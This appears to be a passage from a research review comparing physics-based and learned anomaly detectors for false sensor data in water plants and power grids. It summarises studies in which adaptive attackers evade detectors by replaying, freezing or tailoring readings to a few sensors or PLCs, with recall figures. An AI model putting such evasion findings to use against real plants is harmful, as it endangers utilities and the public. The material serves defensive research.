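| 118-bus | Prediction from a few readings | 354.7 | 16.0 | 4% | 99% |
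| 118-bus | Autoencoder | 354.7 | 12.4 | 5% | 99% |
| 118-bus | Adversarial | 354.7 | 8.0 | 2% | 99% |

The two-sided test raised false alarms on about 4% of normal readings, a rate similar to the usual test's. It needs no examples of attacks and adds less than a microsecond to a calculation that takes 45.5 milliseconds on the larger grid.

Liu and colleagues trained the same classifiers on raw readings and on residuals, using 100 labelled examples each of normal and false readings. Averaged over the six cases, the F1 score of a support vector machine rose from 0.67 on raw readings to 0.99 on residuals, while that of a method based on decision trees rose only from 0.93 to 0.96. The raw readings therefore contained the evidence needed to detect false ones, but some methods could use it only after state estimation had removed the plant's movements.

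They also gave the residuals to three standard anomaly detectors, including an autoencoder, trained only on normal data. None flagged more than 6% of the false readings, although two flagged about 5% of normal ones. These detectors flag inputs far from the normal ones, but residuals with too little noise lie near the centre of the normal data. Removing the plant's movements from the readings is not enough if the alarm rule treats unusually small residuals as especially normal.

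The two-sided test works against attackers who replace the readings entirely with a network's output, but not against those who shift real readings along the manifold, because the shifted readings keep their noise. Liu and colleagues also excluded attackers who adapt to the test, and left those who restore normal residual statistics to future work. They did check whether stopping training early would help the attacker. It left larger errors in the readings, and whenever the usual test caught no more than 6% of these attacks, the two-sided test caught at least 73%.

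Unusual noise also weakens the test. On the 14-bus grid, it detected 99.8% of the autoencoder's readings in a separate experiment with normally distributed noise, but only 70% to 88% when the noise was correlated or had a different distribution. All the data came from simulated grids with fixed connections. The study also didn't run an autoencoder detector on the raw readings, so it doesn't measure how many of these attacks such a detector would accept.

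### One detector with and without a conservation law

Researchers can find out what an equation adds by testing the same network with and without it. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, did this with pedestrian counters in Melbourne. The equation is based on the fact that people who walk into a junction must walk out again, apart from those who use nearby buildings, stations or car parks. The 58 counters covered only 1.18% of the city's street segments, so the network had to estimate the flow on the rest.

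The attacker knew the whole detector and searched for the false counts that would distort the estimated flows most without raising an alarm. The researchers recalibrated the threshold for each version to keep the false-alarm rates equal.

An attacker who compromised one counter could misplace 9.4% of the city's pedestrian-hours without a conservation law and 4.3% with it, a reduction of 54%. An attacker who compromised 20 counters, about a third of the total, could misplace 62.8% without the law, and the law reduced this by only 19%. An attacker with many counters can invent a pattern of flows that nearly balances at every junction.

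The most informative test replaced the street map with a network that linked nearby segments whether or not people could walk between them. With five compromised counters, the detector then reduced damage by only 9%, down from 39%, although it kept most of its ability to catch simple attacks. Knowing which sensors are close together was therefore enough to detect crude falsifications, but constraining a careful attacker required the real map. Using the law only in training reduced the damage by 15%, and using it only in the alarm score reduced it by 21%.

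This is good evidence that a true conservation law rules out some false readings that a learned pattern would accept. But pedestrian counts are very different from pump pressures, and the network had to estimate how many people entered and left buildings. The attacker's search may also have missed the most damaging false counts, and a better search could reduce the measured benefit.

### Readings that only the learned detector rejects

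A learned detector can also reject readings that a physical check accepts. Suppose the two gauges normally read about 50 kilopascals, with the same variation as before, and the learned detector tests the code as well as the reconstruction error.

| Readings | Difference, in standard deviations | Distance from usual pressure, in standard deviations | Physical check | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
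| 50.0, 50.1 | 1 | 0 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 50.0, 50.5 | 5 | 0 | Rejects | Accepts |
| 90.0, 90.1 | 1 | 4 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 50.0, 90.0 | 400 | 0 and 4 | Rejects | Rejects |

The physical check requires the gauges to agree closely but lets them agree on any pressure, so it accepts a thin region that extends without limit. The learned detector accepts a thicker region because it tolerates larger disagreements between the gauges. That region covers only the pressures in the training data, provided that the detector tests the autoencoder's code (its compressed representation of the readings) or reconstructs unfamiliar pressures badly.

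The third row corresponds to the attack that Wang and colleagues simulated on the 118-bus grid, where the false readings fitted the equations but not the grid's usual operation. Each detector accepts some readings that the other rejects. Adding physical equations to a learned detector can therefore catch more false readings, but replacing it with equations would let through some that the learned detector would have caught.

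### An experiment to separate the causes

Existing comparisons usually change several things at once, such as the model, inputs and alarm rule. A better experiment would use a simulated water network, so that researchers could vary daily swings in demand without changing the meter noise. They would falsify one gauge's readings by known multiples of its normal disagreement with a neighbouring gauge. They would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate, measured on fresh normal data, and train each neural network many times from different random weights.

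If the plant's large swings cause the misses, doubling them should make the learned detector miss larger offsets without affecting the physical check. The researchers could then keep the trained network and rescale its errors to account for the errors' normal sizes and correlations. If the detector then caught most of the attacks it had missed, the network had learned the relation but the averaging had obscured it. Otherwise, the network hadn't learned the relation precisely enough.

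If the misses come from the detector behaving poorly outside its training data, they should instead cluster beyond the normal range or in the gaps between operating modes, and they should change with the random starting weights. If the length of the autoencoder's code matters, detection should be best at some intermediate length and worse at shorter or longer ones.

The researchers could also add the difference between the two gauges as a 44th signal, scaled by its own standard deviation. An offset of 0.5 would appear as a change of 5 in that signal, compared with 0.05 in the original gauge. If detection improved sharply, the autoencoder had lacked a suitable input. They would have to check that the network hadn't used one of its code values to copy the new signal, because then it would copy the false offset too.

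## What happened when attackers tried to hide from the detectors

An offset on one pressure gauge can evade a learned detector even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector. An adaptive attacker should do better, and several groups have tested this on data from SWaT, WADI and BATADAL. Most found that learned detectors then missed many of the attacks they had caught before, but one found that the attacker could avoid an alarm only by giving up the intended damage.

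Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2021, so their scores are a poor guide to the best detectors of 2026. The disagreement still matters because it is about what an attacker must control to hide, and newer networks alone don't change that.

### Hiding from an autoencoder

Erba and colleagues attacked the autoencoder that Taormina and Galelli developed for water networks. Their attacker was already tampering with the plant and hid this by falsifying only the readings sent to the monitor, so the physical damage continued. The table gives the detector's recall for different kinds of attacker access. An attacker with "recordings" had past normal readings but knew only that the detector used deep learning.

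| Attacker's access | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Every sensor, replaying old readings | 0 | 0.07 |
| Every sensor, full knowledge of the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Every sensor, recordings | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One PLC's sensors, replaying old readings | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One PLC's sensors, full knowledge of the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One PLC's sensors, recordings of the whole plant | 0.34 | 0.36 |
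| One PLC's sensors, recordings of those sensors only | 0.39 | 0.45 |

An attacker who could replay every sensor's readings didn't need to know anything about the detector to evade it, because the detector had learned what is normal from the same kind of data.

Replaying old sensor readings often made an attack easier to detect when the attacker couldn't alter every signal. On BATADAL, replaying 35 of the 43 signals raised recall from 0.60 to 0.69, and replaying 25 raised it to 0.94, because the old readings conflicted with the current ones. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the sensors.

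The detailed results don't support such a neat threshold. On WADI, replay raised recall only when it covered between 15 and 60 of the 82 sensors. Recall fell to 0.55 with 70 sensors replayed and to 0.44 with four. On BATADAL, replaying the sensors of a single PLC cut recall to 0.36, perhaps because those sensors measure closely related quantities and stay consistent when replayed together. The other partial replays used the sensors that the attacker with full knowledge had altered most often, which may not be the best ones to replay. A utility therefore can't assume that replaying only some sensors will make an attack easier to detect.

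Attackers who tailored their changes to the detector needed to control far fewer sensors. With full knowledge of the detector and control of four of the 82 WADI sensors, they cut its recall from 0.68 to 0.12. With two sensors, they cut it to 0.25. On BATADAL, controlling four of the 43 signals cut recall only to 0.35. The researchers picked the sensors in hindsight, separately for each attack, so a real attacker would probably do worse. Limiting the attacker to one PLC is more realistic. This also cut recall to 0.12 on WADI, but that plant has only three PLCs, so each one handles many sensors.

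An attack can still be detected when recall is 0.12. WADI's attacks last about ten minutes and its readings arrive every second, so 12% of a typical attack is more than a minute of alarms, and one alarm may be enough to alert an operator. The average can also combine attacks that never raised an alarm with others that raised many.

The attacker with recordings still brought recall down to about 0.25 on both datasets when given only a tenth of the normal data. The attack also worked on two detectors that aren't autoencoders and instead predict readings. When Erba and colleagues sent them the same false BATADAL readings, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for a recurrent network (an LSTM) and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional one.

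They also ran a small live test on the WADI plant, carrying out five physical manipulations that lasted between one and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of them. When they altered the readings as an attacker with control of every sensor would, it caught none. The detector had learned from only 15 hours of normal operation and had produced two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours, so it was not a strong detector. But the test shows that an attacker can calculate the false readings fast enough for a running plant, which rules out one objection to the other results.

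### Four detectors without neural networks

Erba and Tippenhauer asked whether other data-driven detectors would do better. Their attacker had past recordings but did not know the plant's physics or the alarm thresholds. Freezing the sensor readings cut recall to 0.06 or less in three of the four detectors, but not in the fourth, a support vector machine that compares several sensors over time.

Replaying every sensor defeated all four detectors. The support vector machine's recall fell to zero, but it was still 0.77 when the attacker could replay only two of the machine's three sensors, and 0.96 with only one. Partial control did much more damage to the detector that learns rules from data, even though it had access to relations between sensors. An attacker who controlled four of 43 signals, from at most three of the nine PLCs, cut its recall from 0.47 to 0.014 by either replaying or freezing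 readings.

Random values hid the attacks less well. The detector that predicts a pressure from its past values flagged attacks disguised with one version of random values slightly more often than undisguised attacks (recall of 0.31 versus 0.28).

Some of these detectors were imperfect copies of the originals. Erba and Tippenhauer rebuilt two of them from published descriptions, could not reproduce the rule-learning detector's published results on SWaT and WADI, and had to infer another detector's threshold from a graph. The three detectors that failed had low recall to begin with. Poor copying might explain that, but not why recall then fell almost to zero when the readings stopped changing. The support vector machine's perfect score isn't directly comparable, because it came from simulated data with only three sensors.

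### Evasion that cost the attacker the damage

Kravchik and Shabtai reached the opposite conclusion about neural networks. Their attacker knew everything about the detector, could alter several sensors, and could prepare the false readings in advance. But the PLC and the detector received the same readings, so the false ones had to mislead the PLC without triggering the detector.

Researchers took 18 SWaT attacks that relied on false sensor readings and searched for versions that would raise no alarm. In one, a false high level in a tank makes the controller drain it too far. When the detector monitored only that level, the search succeeded, and the false readings would still have drained the tank. When the researchers gave the detector one more signal, the search still found readings that raised no alarm, but these would no longer have drained the tank. Autoencoders gave the same result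 as convolutional networks. For some attacks, the search failed even against a detector with a single signal. When the researchers allowed only small changes to the readings, the search failed in every experiment.

A simple tank helps explain why one extra signal can matter so much. Suppose a controller stops filling a tank when the level reaches 800 millimetres. To make the tank overflow, an attacker must report a level that stays below 800 while water pours in. That level may look normal by itself, but it conflicts with the inflow meter's reading. If the attacker instead reports a rising level to match the meter, the controller stops the flow when the reported level reaches 800. An attacker who also controls the inflow meter can avoid this conflict, but may create another one further upstream.

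Kravchik and Shabtai give a similar explanation. They say the laws of physics, the smoothness of real signals and the PLC's logic tightly constrain the attacker, and suggest that operators can trust neural networks trained on physical processes more than networks trained on other data, such as images.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers had no access to the plant, so they edited recorded data and judged from the readings whether the damage would still have happened. They illustrate the result with individual attacks and don't give a change in recall. The level sensor that has read too high since before monitoring began is also a counterexample in principle. It sends the same false readings to the controller and the detector without raising an alarm, so an attacker who can send only one version of the readings can still evade detection and have some physical effect.

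### Where the false readings enter

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fact that Erba and colleagues' attacker could deceive the monitor without affecting the controller, while Kravchik and Shabtai's could not. Zizzo and colleagues' own experiment comes close to testing this explanation. They used the same plant, SWaT, and an attacker who knew the detector fully and could predict everything about the plant except sensor noise. The main difference was that the false readings went only to the monitor.

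Their detector was an LSTM that predicts the next reading and adds up its errors over ten time steps. They tested one version that monitored 12 sensors and another that also monitored pumps and valves, 26 signals in total. They counted an attack as hidden only if it raised no alarm from beginning to end, a stricter standard than low recall.

| | 12 sensors | 26 sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
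| Attacks detected when nobody hid them | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Detected attacks that the attacker then hid | 23 of 24 | 27 of 29 |
| Average number of signals falsified | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Hidden attacks that a retrained detector also missed | 18 of 23 | 15 of 27 |

The share of whole attacks detected fell from 71% to 3% in the first version and from 85% to 6% in the second. The few attacks still detected were exposed by sensor noise that the attacker couldn't predict.

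Attackers had to falsify more signals to hide attacks that disturbed more of the plant. With 12 sensors, hiding attacks that had raised alarms on fewer than six took an average of 1.4 falsified sensors, and hiding the rest took 5.6. Replay again did worse, needing an average of 10.3 of the 26 signals and failing to hide six attacks. When attackers could not falsify the pump and valve signals, replay hid only two attacks.

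This supports the explanation based on where false readings enter, because attackers with similar knowledge of the same plant succeeded when they no longer had to deceive the controller too. It isn't proof, because the two studies also used different networks, sensors and methods of searching for false readings. Zizzo and colleagues found that searches against this kind of detector can easily go wrong, because changing a reading also changes the detector's later predictions. Methods that work well on images may therefore fail even when suitable false readings exist. Kravchik and Shabtai adapted their search to this problem, but a failed search is still weaker evidence than a successful one.

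Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker knew about as much as an attacker can, and the first tests put no limit on the size of its changes. Its weakness was that it controlled only sensors. Kravchik and Shabtai defend this choice as more realistic, because sensors are often spread over a large area while the PLC sits in a guarded building. That is reasonable for an attacker who has reached only a remote sensor. But the earlier version of Stuxnet blocked the control program's commands, so its false readings didn't have to cause the damage. An attacker who hijacks a PLC can do the same. Kravchik and Shabtai's result probably holds for many attackers who control only sensors, but it offers little reassurance about those who control a PLC or the supervisory network.

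The two positions aren't always separate. Erba, Murillo and colleagues point out in *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* that a PLC may send its readings both to SCADA and to other PLCs. An attacker who alters everything that leaves the first PLC may hide from the monitor but also change what a second PLC does. Experiments on recorded data leave out this side effect.

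### How practical the attacks are

That 2024 paper also reviews which published attacks are feasible on a running plant. It considers replay and the methods of the 2020 autoencoder study feasible, but doubts those of Zizzo and colleagues because their attacker must know in advance how the plant will respond to being attacked, which recordings of normal operation don't show. Several of the people who devised the attacks it considers feasible also helped write the paper, but the objection seems sound. The figure of 2.87 sensors is therefore an estimate for an exceptionally well-informed attacker.

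Despite this objection, the detectors remain vulnerable. According to the same review, a later attack evaded several published detectors by altering only the current readings, with full knowledge of the detector but no knowledge of the future. The network may be a bigger obstacle for the attacker. When Erba, Murillo and colleagues replayed old traffic on an emulated plant network, the replay sometimes caused communication errors, and the readings that arrived weren't the ones the attacker had intended.

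### An attack on a network and a set of rules together

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested an attacker who faced both a recurrent network that predicts readings and 23 rules that engineers had written for SWaT. One rule, for example, requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the first tank's level falls to 500 millimetres. The attacker could alter the data passing between the PLCs and their sensors and actuators. They had complete knowledge of the network, but could learn only whether a given set of readings passed the rules.

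The study mainly reports that the network's accuracy on SWaT fell from 89% to 29%. But this attacker also tried to make normal readings look abnormal, so the drop in accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, which recall and precision measure separately.

| Signals altered | SWaT recall | SWaT precision | WADI recall | WADI precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
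| Sensors, by 1% | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Sensors, by 10% | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Sensors, by 1%, and actuators | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Sensors, by 10%, and actuators | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| As above, adjusted to pass the rules | 0.76 | 0.14 | not tested | not tested |

Accuracy fell to 29% in the fifth row mainly because the network flagged so many normal records. It still flagged 84% of the attacked ones. The best evidence of hiding is in the second row, where changes of only 1% reduced recall on SWaT from 0.86 to 0.53. On WADI, changes to the sensors hardly affected recall, and changes to the actuators increased it.

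After altering the records, Jia and colleagues also recalculated which ones counted as attacks by checking whether the new readings left the accepted ranges. The rows may therefore cover different sets of attacks, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

The rules caught 88% of the altered data when the attacker ignored them. One rule made 71% of those detections, and seven caught nothing. The attacker then passed the rules by adjusting the pumps and valves, but the network still flagged 76% of attacked records. The effect on the network was closer to a flood of false alarms than to evasion, with about six of every seven alarms wrong, although Jia and colleagues describe the attack as evading both defences. False alarms could help an attacker if operators stop responding, but they don't hide the attack. The attacker also had to find out which readings passed the rules. On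 a live plant, each failed attempt would risk an alarm unless the attacker had a private copy of the rule checker.

As a defence, Jia and colleagues trained a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to tell altered data from original data. Both were at least 99% accurate on alterations like those in their training data, but other kinds were harder to detect. On SWaT, the neural network trained on large changes to all signals did no better than guessing when only the sensors had changed. When the classifiers were trained on the smallest changes, 1% to the sensors alone, the neural network was between 78% and 99% accurate on every kind of alteration, and the random forest was 99% accurate on all of them.

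Jia and colleagues conclude that it is hard to build such a defence without knowing what the attacker will do. Their results suggest that training on the subtlest alterations available is a sensible way to start. But even the 99% figure applies only to attackers who don't adapt to the new classifiers, because the study didn't test any who do.

### Evasion of physical-model detectors

Adaptive attackers have also evaded detectors based on equations. Four well-chosen meters were enough to defeat the bad data detector in every grid that Liu, Ning and Reiter tested. Urbina and colleagues' detector would have caught none of the attacks they designed to stay under its threshold. Jia and colleagues' attacker got past the SWaT rules without seeing them. A comparison is unfair if it tests a learned detector against adaptive attacks but a physical-model detector only against random faults or crude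 forgeries.

Studies of robotic vehicles, such as drones, disagree much as the studies of water plants do. Some detectors for these vehicles predict sensor readings with an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems. Erba and Tippenhauer note that two studies reached different conclusions about how well this filter withstands false readings, and attribute the conflict to different assumptions about the attacker. One study, by Quinonez and colleagues in 2020, excludes attackers who falsify every sensor and actuator. Its detector needs at least one sensor and actuator pair that gives accurate readings.

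Learned detectors, like equations, can expose a false reading only by comparing it with something the attacker hasn't also falsified. The autoencoder did best against partial replay when many of the sensors still reported current values, and the support vector machine failed completely only when the attacker replaced all three of its sensors. Engineers can use equations to work out in advance which meters an attacker would need, but researchers have had to attack neural networks to find this out.

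### Newer results and a fair test

Two 2026 studies bear on the dispute indirectly. In Xiao and Weng's grid experiment, an attacker who had learned from past readings evaded a learned detector and the standard grid test at similar rates. The Melbourne pedestrian study is closer to Kravchik and Shabtai's idea that physical constraints limit an attacker. In that study, a conservation law reduced the damage an attacker could do, though much less when the attacker controlled many counters. The attacker's false counts went only to the monitor, so a constraint can help even when the attacker doesn't have to deceive a controller.

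Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, used a program to search for new ways to push a plant into an unsafe state, and repeatedly retrained the detector on the cases it misclassified. In the final tests, the detector identified 89 of 103 attacks on a simulated chemical plant and 38 of 44 on a robotic arm, about 86% for each. This is promising for detecting attacks that differ from those in the original training data. But the program was searching for ways to cause harm, not to hide it, and it had no chance to adapt to the final detector. Repeated retraining also gives an attacker a chance to corrupt the training data.

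A fair test would let the attacker choose an attack after the detector is fixed, on a plant that responds to false readings. The 2024 framework of Erba, Murillo and colleagues, which connects a simulated water network to emulated PLCs, would be a reasonable place to start. Researchers would give the attacker a physical goal, such as making a particular tank overflow, and measure the true water level as well as the alarms. They would run every attack three times, once with the same false readings sent to the controller and the monitor, once with false readings sent only to the monitor, and once with different false readings sent to each.

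The detectors should include an autoencoder, a predictive network, a physical-model detector and a combination of these, all set to the same false-alarm rate on fresh normal data. Each should face an attacker who has adapted to it. The attacker's control should grow one PLC at a time, because choosing the best few sensors in hindsight overstates what an attacker could do. The results should include recall, the share of attacks that raise no alarm, and the time to the first alarm.

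The researchers would also have to show that their attacker is competent. They could first test the search on a case where undetectable false readings certainly exist, such as a sensor with a constant offset from the start. If the search misses those, its failures elsewhere are not evidence that an attack is impossible. If it finds them but still can't make the tank overflow undetected when the controller and monitor share the same readings, Kravchik and Shabtai were right about that kind of attacker. If a better search makes the tank overflow without raising an alarm, Kravchik and Shabtai got their result because their search was too weak.

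## Results when both kinds run on the same plant

A fair comparison of how many attacks each kind of detector catches when attackers haven't adapted to it requires giving both kinds the same data and the same limit on false alarms. The most direct comparisons come from BATADAL, the simulated water network. A hydraulic model won the original competition, and in 2026 a set of physical checks scored far above six learned detectors. But other learned detectors have matched those checks on the same attacks after more careful tuning. Simple physical checks also miss many attacks on the SWaT plant.

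### The original competition

All seven BATADAL teams received the same normal data, a development set in which some attacks were labelled, and a computer model of the water network. According to Taormina and colleagues, only Housh and Ohar built their detector around that model. It estimated the demand for water at every junction from the SCADA readings, then ran the hydraulic simulator EPANET with those demands. Finally, it classified the differences between simulated and reported readings as normal or suspicious.

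The organisers ranked the entries by the average of two scores. The first measured the delay before the first alarm as a share of the attack's length, with shorter delays scoring higher. The second was the average of recall and the share of normal hours without an alarm. The false-alarm rates and F1 scores below are calculated from the published counts of hours.

| Main method of the entry | Ranking score | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
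|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic simulation (Housh and Ohar) | 0.970 | 0.953 | 0.3% | 0.970 |
| Outlier tests, neural network and PCA | 0.949 | 0.921 | 4.1% | 0.881 |
| PCA | 0.927 | 0.838 | 0.3% | 0.906 |
| Recurrent neural networks | 0.894 | 0.889 | 2.7% | 0.889 |
| Rule checks and a variational autoencoder | 0.802 | 0.857 | 32.2% | 0.538 |
| Control rules, statistics and hydraulic relations | 0.773 | 0.329 | 0.8% | 0.483 |
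| Random forest | 0.534 | 0.396 | 11.6% | 0.422 |

The PCA entry is the best comparison for the hydraulic model because each raised five false alarms in 1,682 normal hours. The hydraulic model flagged 388 of the 407 hours under attack, and PCA flagged 341.

Two entries used some physical knowledge and still did poorly. The autoencoder entry, which also checked physical and operating rules, raised false alarms in almost a third of normal hours. The entry that combined control rules with hydraulic relations missed two-thirds of the attacked hours.

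The winner also had an advantage that no real utility has, because the organisers gave out the same network model they had used to generate the data, and demand followed a regular pattern. Taormina and colleagues warn that uncertain pipe roughness, pump performance and demand could make the method harder to use on a real network. Kravchik and Shabtai excluded it from their comparison as not applicable to real-world cases. That seems too strict, since a utility can calibrate a hydraulic model, but the winner's 0.970 is probably close to the best such a detector could achieve.

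### Twenty checks written by a language model

In November 2026, Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested physical checks that were written by a language model and don't need a complete hydraulic model. They gave the language model a description of the network, including the meaning of each signal, the tank dimensions and the controllers' switching rules. They also gave it four software tools for studying a year of normal data, but no examples of attacks.

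One tool fitted a proposed check to part of the normal data and tested it on another part. It reported how often the check raised a false alarm and how often it detected a shift of half a standard deviation in one of its signals. The language model used these results to revise its checks, then submitted about twenty. Typical checks related a pump's flow to its on/off status and the pressure it added, balanced the flows into and out of a tank, or compared pressures at stations fed by the same pipe.

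The language model supplied only the form of each relation. Ordinary software fitted the constants by least squares, scaled each residual by its normal variation, and raised an alarm when the largest scaled residual passed a threshold. The finished detector ran without the language model and processed three months of hourly readings in 33 milliseconds.

Language models have worked less well as the detector itself. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes an experiment at RWTH Aachen University in which a language model monitored parts of SWaT and raised alarms almost constantly.

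Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues compared the checks with six learned detectors, which used the same normal data, smoothing and threshold rule. The six included familiar types as well as USAD, which uses adversarially trained autoencoders, and an isolation forest, which flags readings that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest.

| Detector | Precision, test attacks | Recall, test attacks | F1, test attacks | F1, development attacks |
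|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.885 | 0.874 | 0.878 | 0.824 |
| Checks by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.862 | 0.640 | 0.731 | 0.769 |
| PCA with T² and Q | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.504 | 0.628 |
| Autoencoder | 0.880 | 0.329 | 0.478 | 0.612 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.766 | 0.329 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| LSTM predictor | 0.885 | 0.191 | 0.311 | 0.539 |
| USAD | 0.682 | 0.171 | 0.273 | 0.147 |
| Isolation forest | 0.590 | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.122 |

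The gain over PCA came entirely from recall, and mostly from four attacks that the attacker had concealed with replayed or offset readings. The Opus checks stayed in alarm for 82% to 99% of each of these attacks, while no learned detector exceeded 36% on any of them. The learned detectors usually detected the start of an attack, then stopped alarming while it continued. In one case, the attacker replayed old pressures at a pumping station, and a check detected that they no longer agreed with live pressures at the neighboring station. As with the two pressure gauges, large daily swings can hide such a disagreement from a learned detector.

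The Opus checks, PCA and the autoencoder all nearly missed attack 14, in which a controller received a false level for one tank and made another tank overflow. The level reported to SCADA stayed within its usual range, and these detectors reacted only to a single brief disturbance. The Opus checks signaled an alarm for 19% of the attack, slightly less than PCA and the autoencoder at 23%. Housh and Ohar's hydraulic model missed only 19 attacked hours in the whole test, so it must have flagged at least 11 of this attack's 30 hours, or 37%. A full simulation can apparently detect effects that the twenty separate Opus checks don't cover.

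The precision and recall in the table imply that the false-alarm rates also differed, at about 2.7% of normal hours for the Opus checks and roughly 1% for PCA and the autoencoder. This difference probably accounts for little of the gap, because the checks also had the highest average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds. It was 0.899 for the checks, 0.713 for PCA and 0.664 for the autoencoder.

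### Whether the learned detectors were good enough

The learned detectors scored low compared with earlier results on the same seven test attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoder reached an F1 of 0.919 and their PCA detector 0.875. The PCA entry in the 2017 competition had an F1 of 0.906 and, at 0.927, the same ranking score as the Opus checks.

Some of this difference comes from tuning. Kravchik and Shabtai used grid searches and genetic algorithms to try many settings, and reported the best result. The 2017 teams had a development set that included attacks. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues used normal data alone, which is closer to the situation of a utility that has never recorded an attack. Their autoencoder isn't unusually poor for one trained this way. The autoencoder in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026), trained on BATADAL data divided among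 several simulated operators, had an F1 of 0.470.

But Kravchik and Shabtai also report average F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.89 for simple one-layer autoencoders, so picking the best settings doesn't explain everything. Their best autoencoder scored 0.44 higher than the 2026 one, a larger gap than the 0.37 between the Opus checks and the best learned detector in the 2026 study. The language model made an average of 52 tool calls to improve its checks, and the study describes no similar search for the learned detectors. The results are therefore good evidence that physical checks can work well without any examples of attacks, but much weaker evidence that a learned detector couldn't do the same.

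### How much of the result is physics

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues also ran two ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to find out how much it contributes.

In the first, the language model wrote its checks from the plant description without seeing any data. F1 on the test attacks fell by 0.28 for Opus, to about 0.60, and by 0.22 for Sonnet, to about 0.51, which is no better than PCA. The relations were sensible but too loose for this network.

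In the second version, the models had the data, but the researchers cut the description to one sentence and replaced every signal's name with an anonymous one. The two language models still reached F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.842. Opus therefore gained at most 0.04 from the full description, and Sonnet did worse with it than with the single sentence. Chance may explain part of Sonnet's result, because each version had only five sessions.

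These ablations make the distinction between physics-based and data-driven detectors less clear. The anonymous version bases its definition of normal on past readings, as a learned detector does, and differs from an autoencoder mainly in testing many narrow relations separately. Physical knowledge still helped in finding those relations. In the transcripts, the language model recognises pumps from pairs of on/off and continuous signals, then writes the kind of relation that pumps obey.

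BATADAL has been public for years, so the language models may also have learned about its attacks in training. The anonymous names make this less likely to be the main explanation but don't rule it out. A test on a plant with unpublished data would be more convincing.

The plant description was more useful for locating attacks. With it, the Opus checks identified the right component for every attack they detected, compared with a localisation accuracy of 0.714 without it. An operator who has to decide which pump to inspect might value better localisation more than a small gain in F1.

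### An attacker who knows the checks

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the checks. The attacks dated from the 2017 competition, so the attackers could not have designed their concealment to evade the new detector. The researchers argue that an attacker would have to forge every reading in a violated relation and, because the checks overlap, readings well beyond the attacked component. This is plausible for an attacker who controls one pumping station, but an attacker who can replay every signal would satisfy most of the checks automatically.

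Nijsse and colleagues tested an attacker who knew a set of physical relations and their exact tolerances, but in a different setting, where several plants trained a shared autoencoder and the attacker tried to corrupt it with false training data. A filter rejected any batch in which more than 1% of the rows violated a relation. The attacker adjusted a batch so that only 0.68% did, and it passed. The adjustment could leave other traces, such as a flow of −62 cubic metres an hour in one batch, which a simple range check would catch. The experiment suggests that a short list of linear relations leaves an informed attacker considerable freedom, but it didn't test evasion of a detector in a running plant.

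### Attacks that physical checks miss on SWaT

The strongest evidence against physical checks comes from invariants that software mines from past data, such as a rule that one pump never runs while a certain valve is shut. *Attack-Level Failure Analysis of Invariant-Rule-Based Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Geumhwan Cho, 2026) audited such rules, and Nijsse and colleagues report that they flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks on SWaT. The rules missed attacks that affected a stage without suitable meters or moved the plant only within its normal noise.

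Nijsse and colleagues found much the same in their own audit. They counted each unbroken run of attacked readings as one attack, which gave 35 attacks, and considered an attack detected if more than 1% of its rows violated a relation. Five mined relations detected 12 of the attacks, and nine detected 20. Adding relations therefore helps, but each one can also cause more false alarms.

Kravchik and Shabtai's earlier convolutional network detected 31 of the 36. The studies used different criteria and false-alarm limits, so the exact difference means little, but the gap is large enough to count against any general claim that physical checks detect more.

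The results may differ from those on BATADAL because the plants differ. All the BATADAL attacks affect tanks, pumps and valves, where the physical relations are simple and the simulated network has many meters. SWaT also doses chemicals and filters water through membranes. The number of checks probably matters too, since nine linear relations can't cover most of a plant with 51 sensors and actuators. The audits are therefore better evidence of gaps in coverage than of the value of equations where a plant has the right meters.

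*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares a third type of model, a digital twin that runs alongside the plant, with a learned detector called TranAD, and the results are closer. On SWaT, their recall was almost identical, at 0.766 for the twin and 0.772 for TranAD, but the twin had significantly higher precision and an F1 of 0.832. On WADI, the twin's F1 was only 0.615. Three of the 15 WADI attacks changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise.

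An earlier study of a working water treatment plant compared invariants derived from the plant's design with those derived from its data. According to the study's abstract in the CPS-VO research archive, neither approach was adequate by itself.

### Simple and complex learned detectors

A newer or larger network doesn't reliably detect more. PCA led the learned detectors in the 2026 BATADAL study. On SWaT, Kravchik and Shabtai applied PCA to seven consecutive readings at a time and got an F1 of 0.879, compared with 0.871 for their convolutional network and 0.844 for an autoencoder. They suggest that many relations between SWaT's signals are linear, the only kind PCA can represent.

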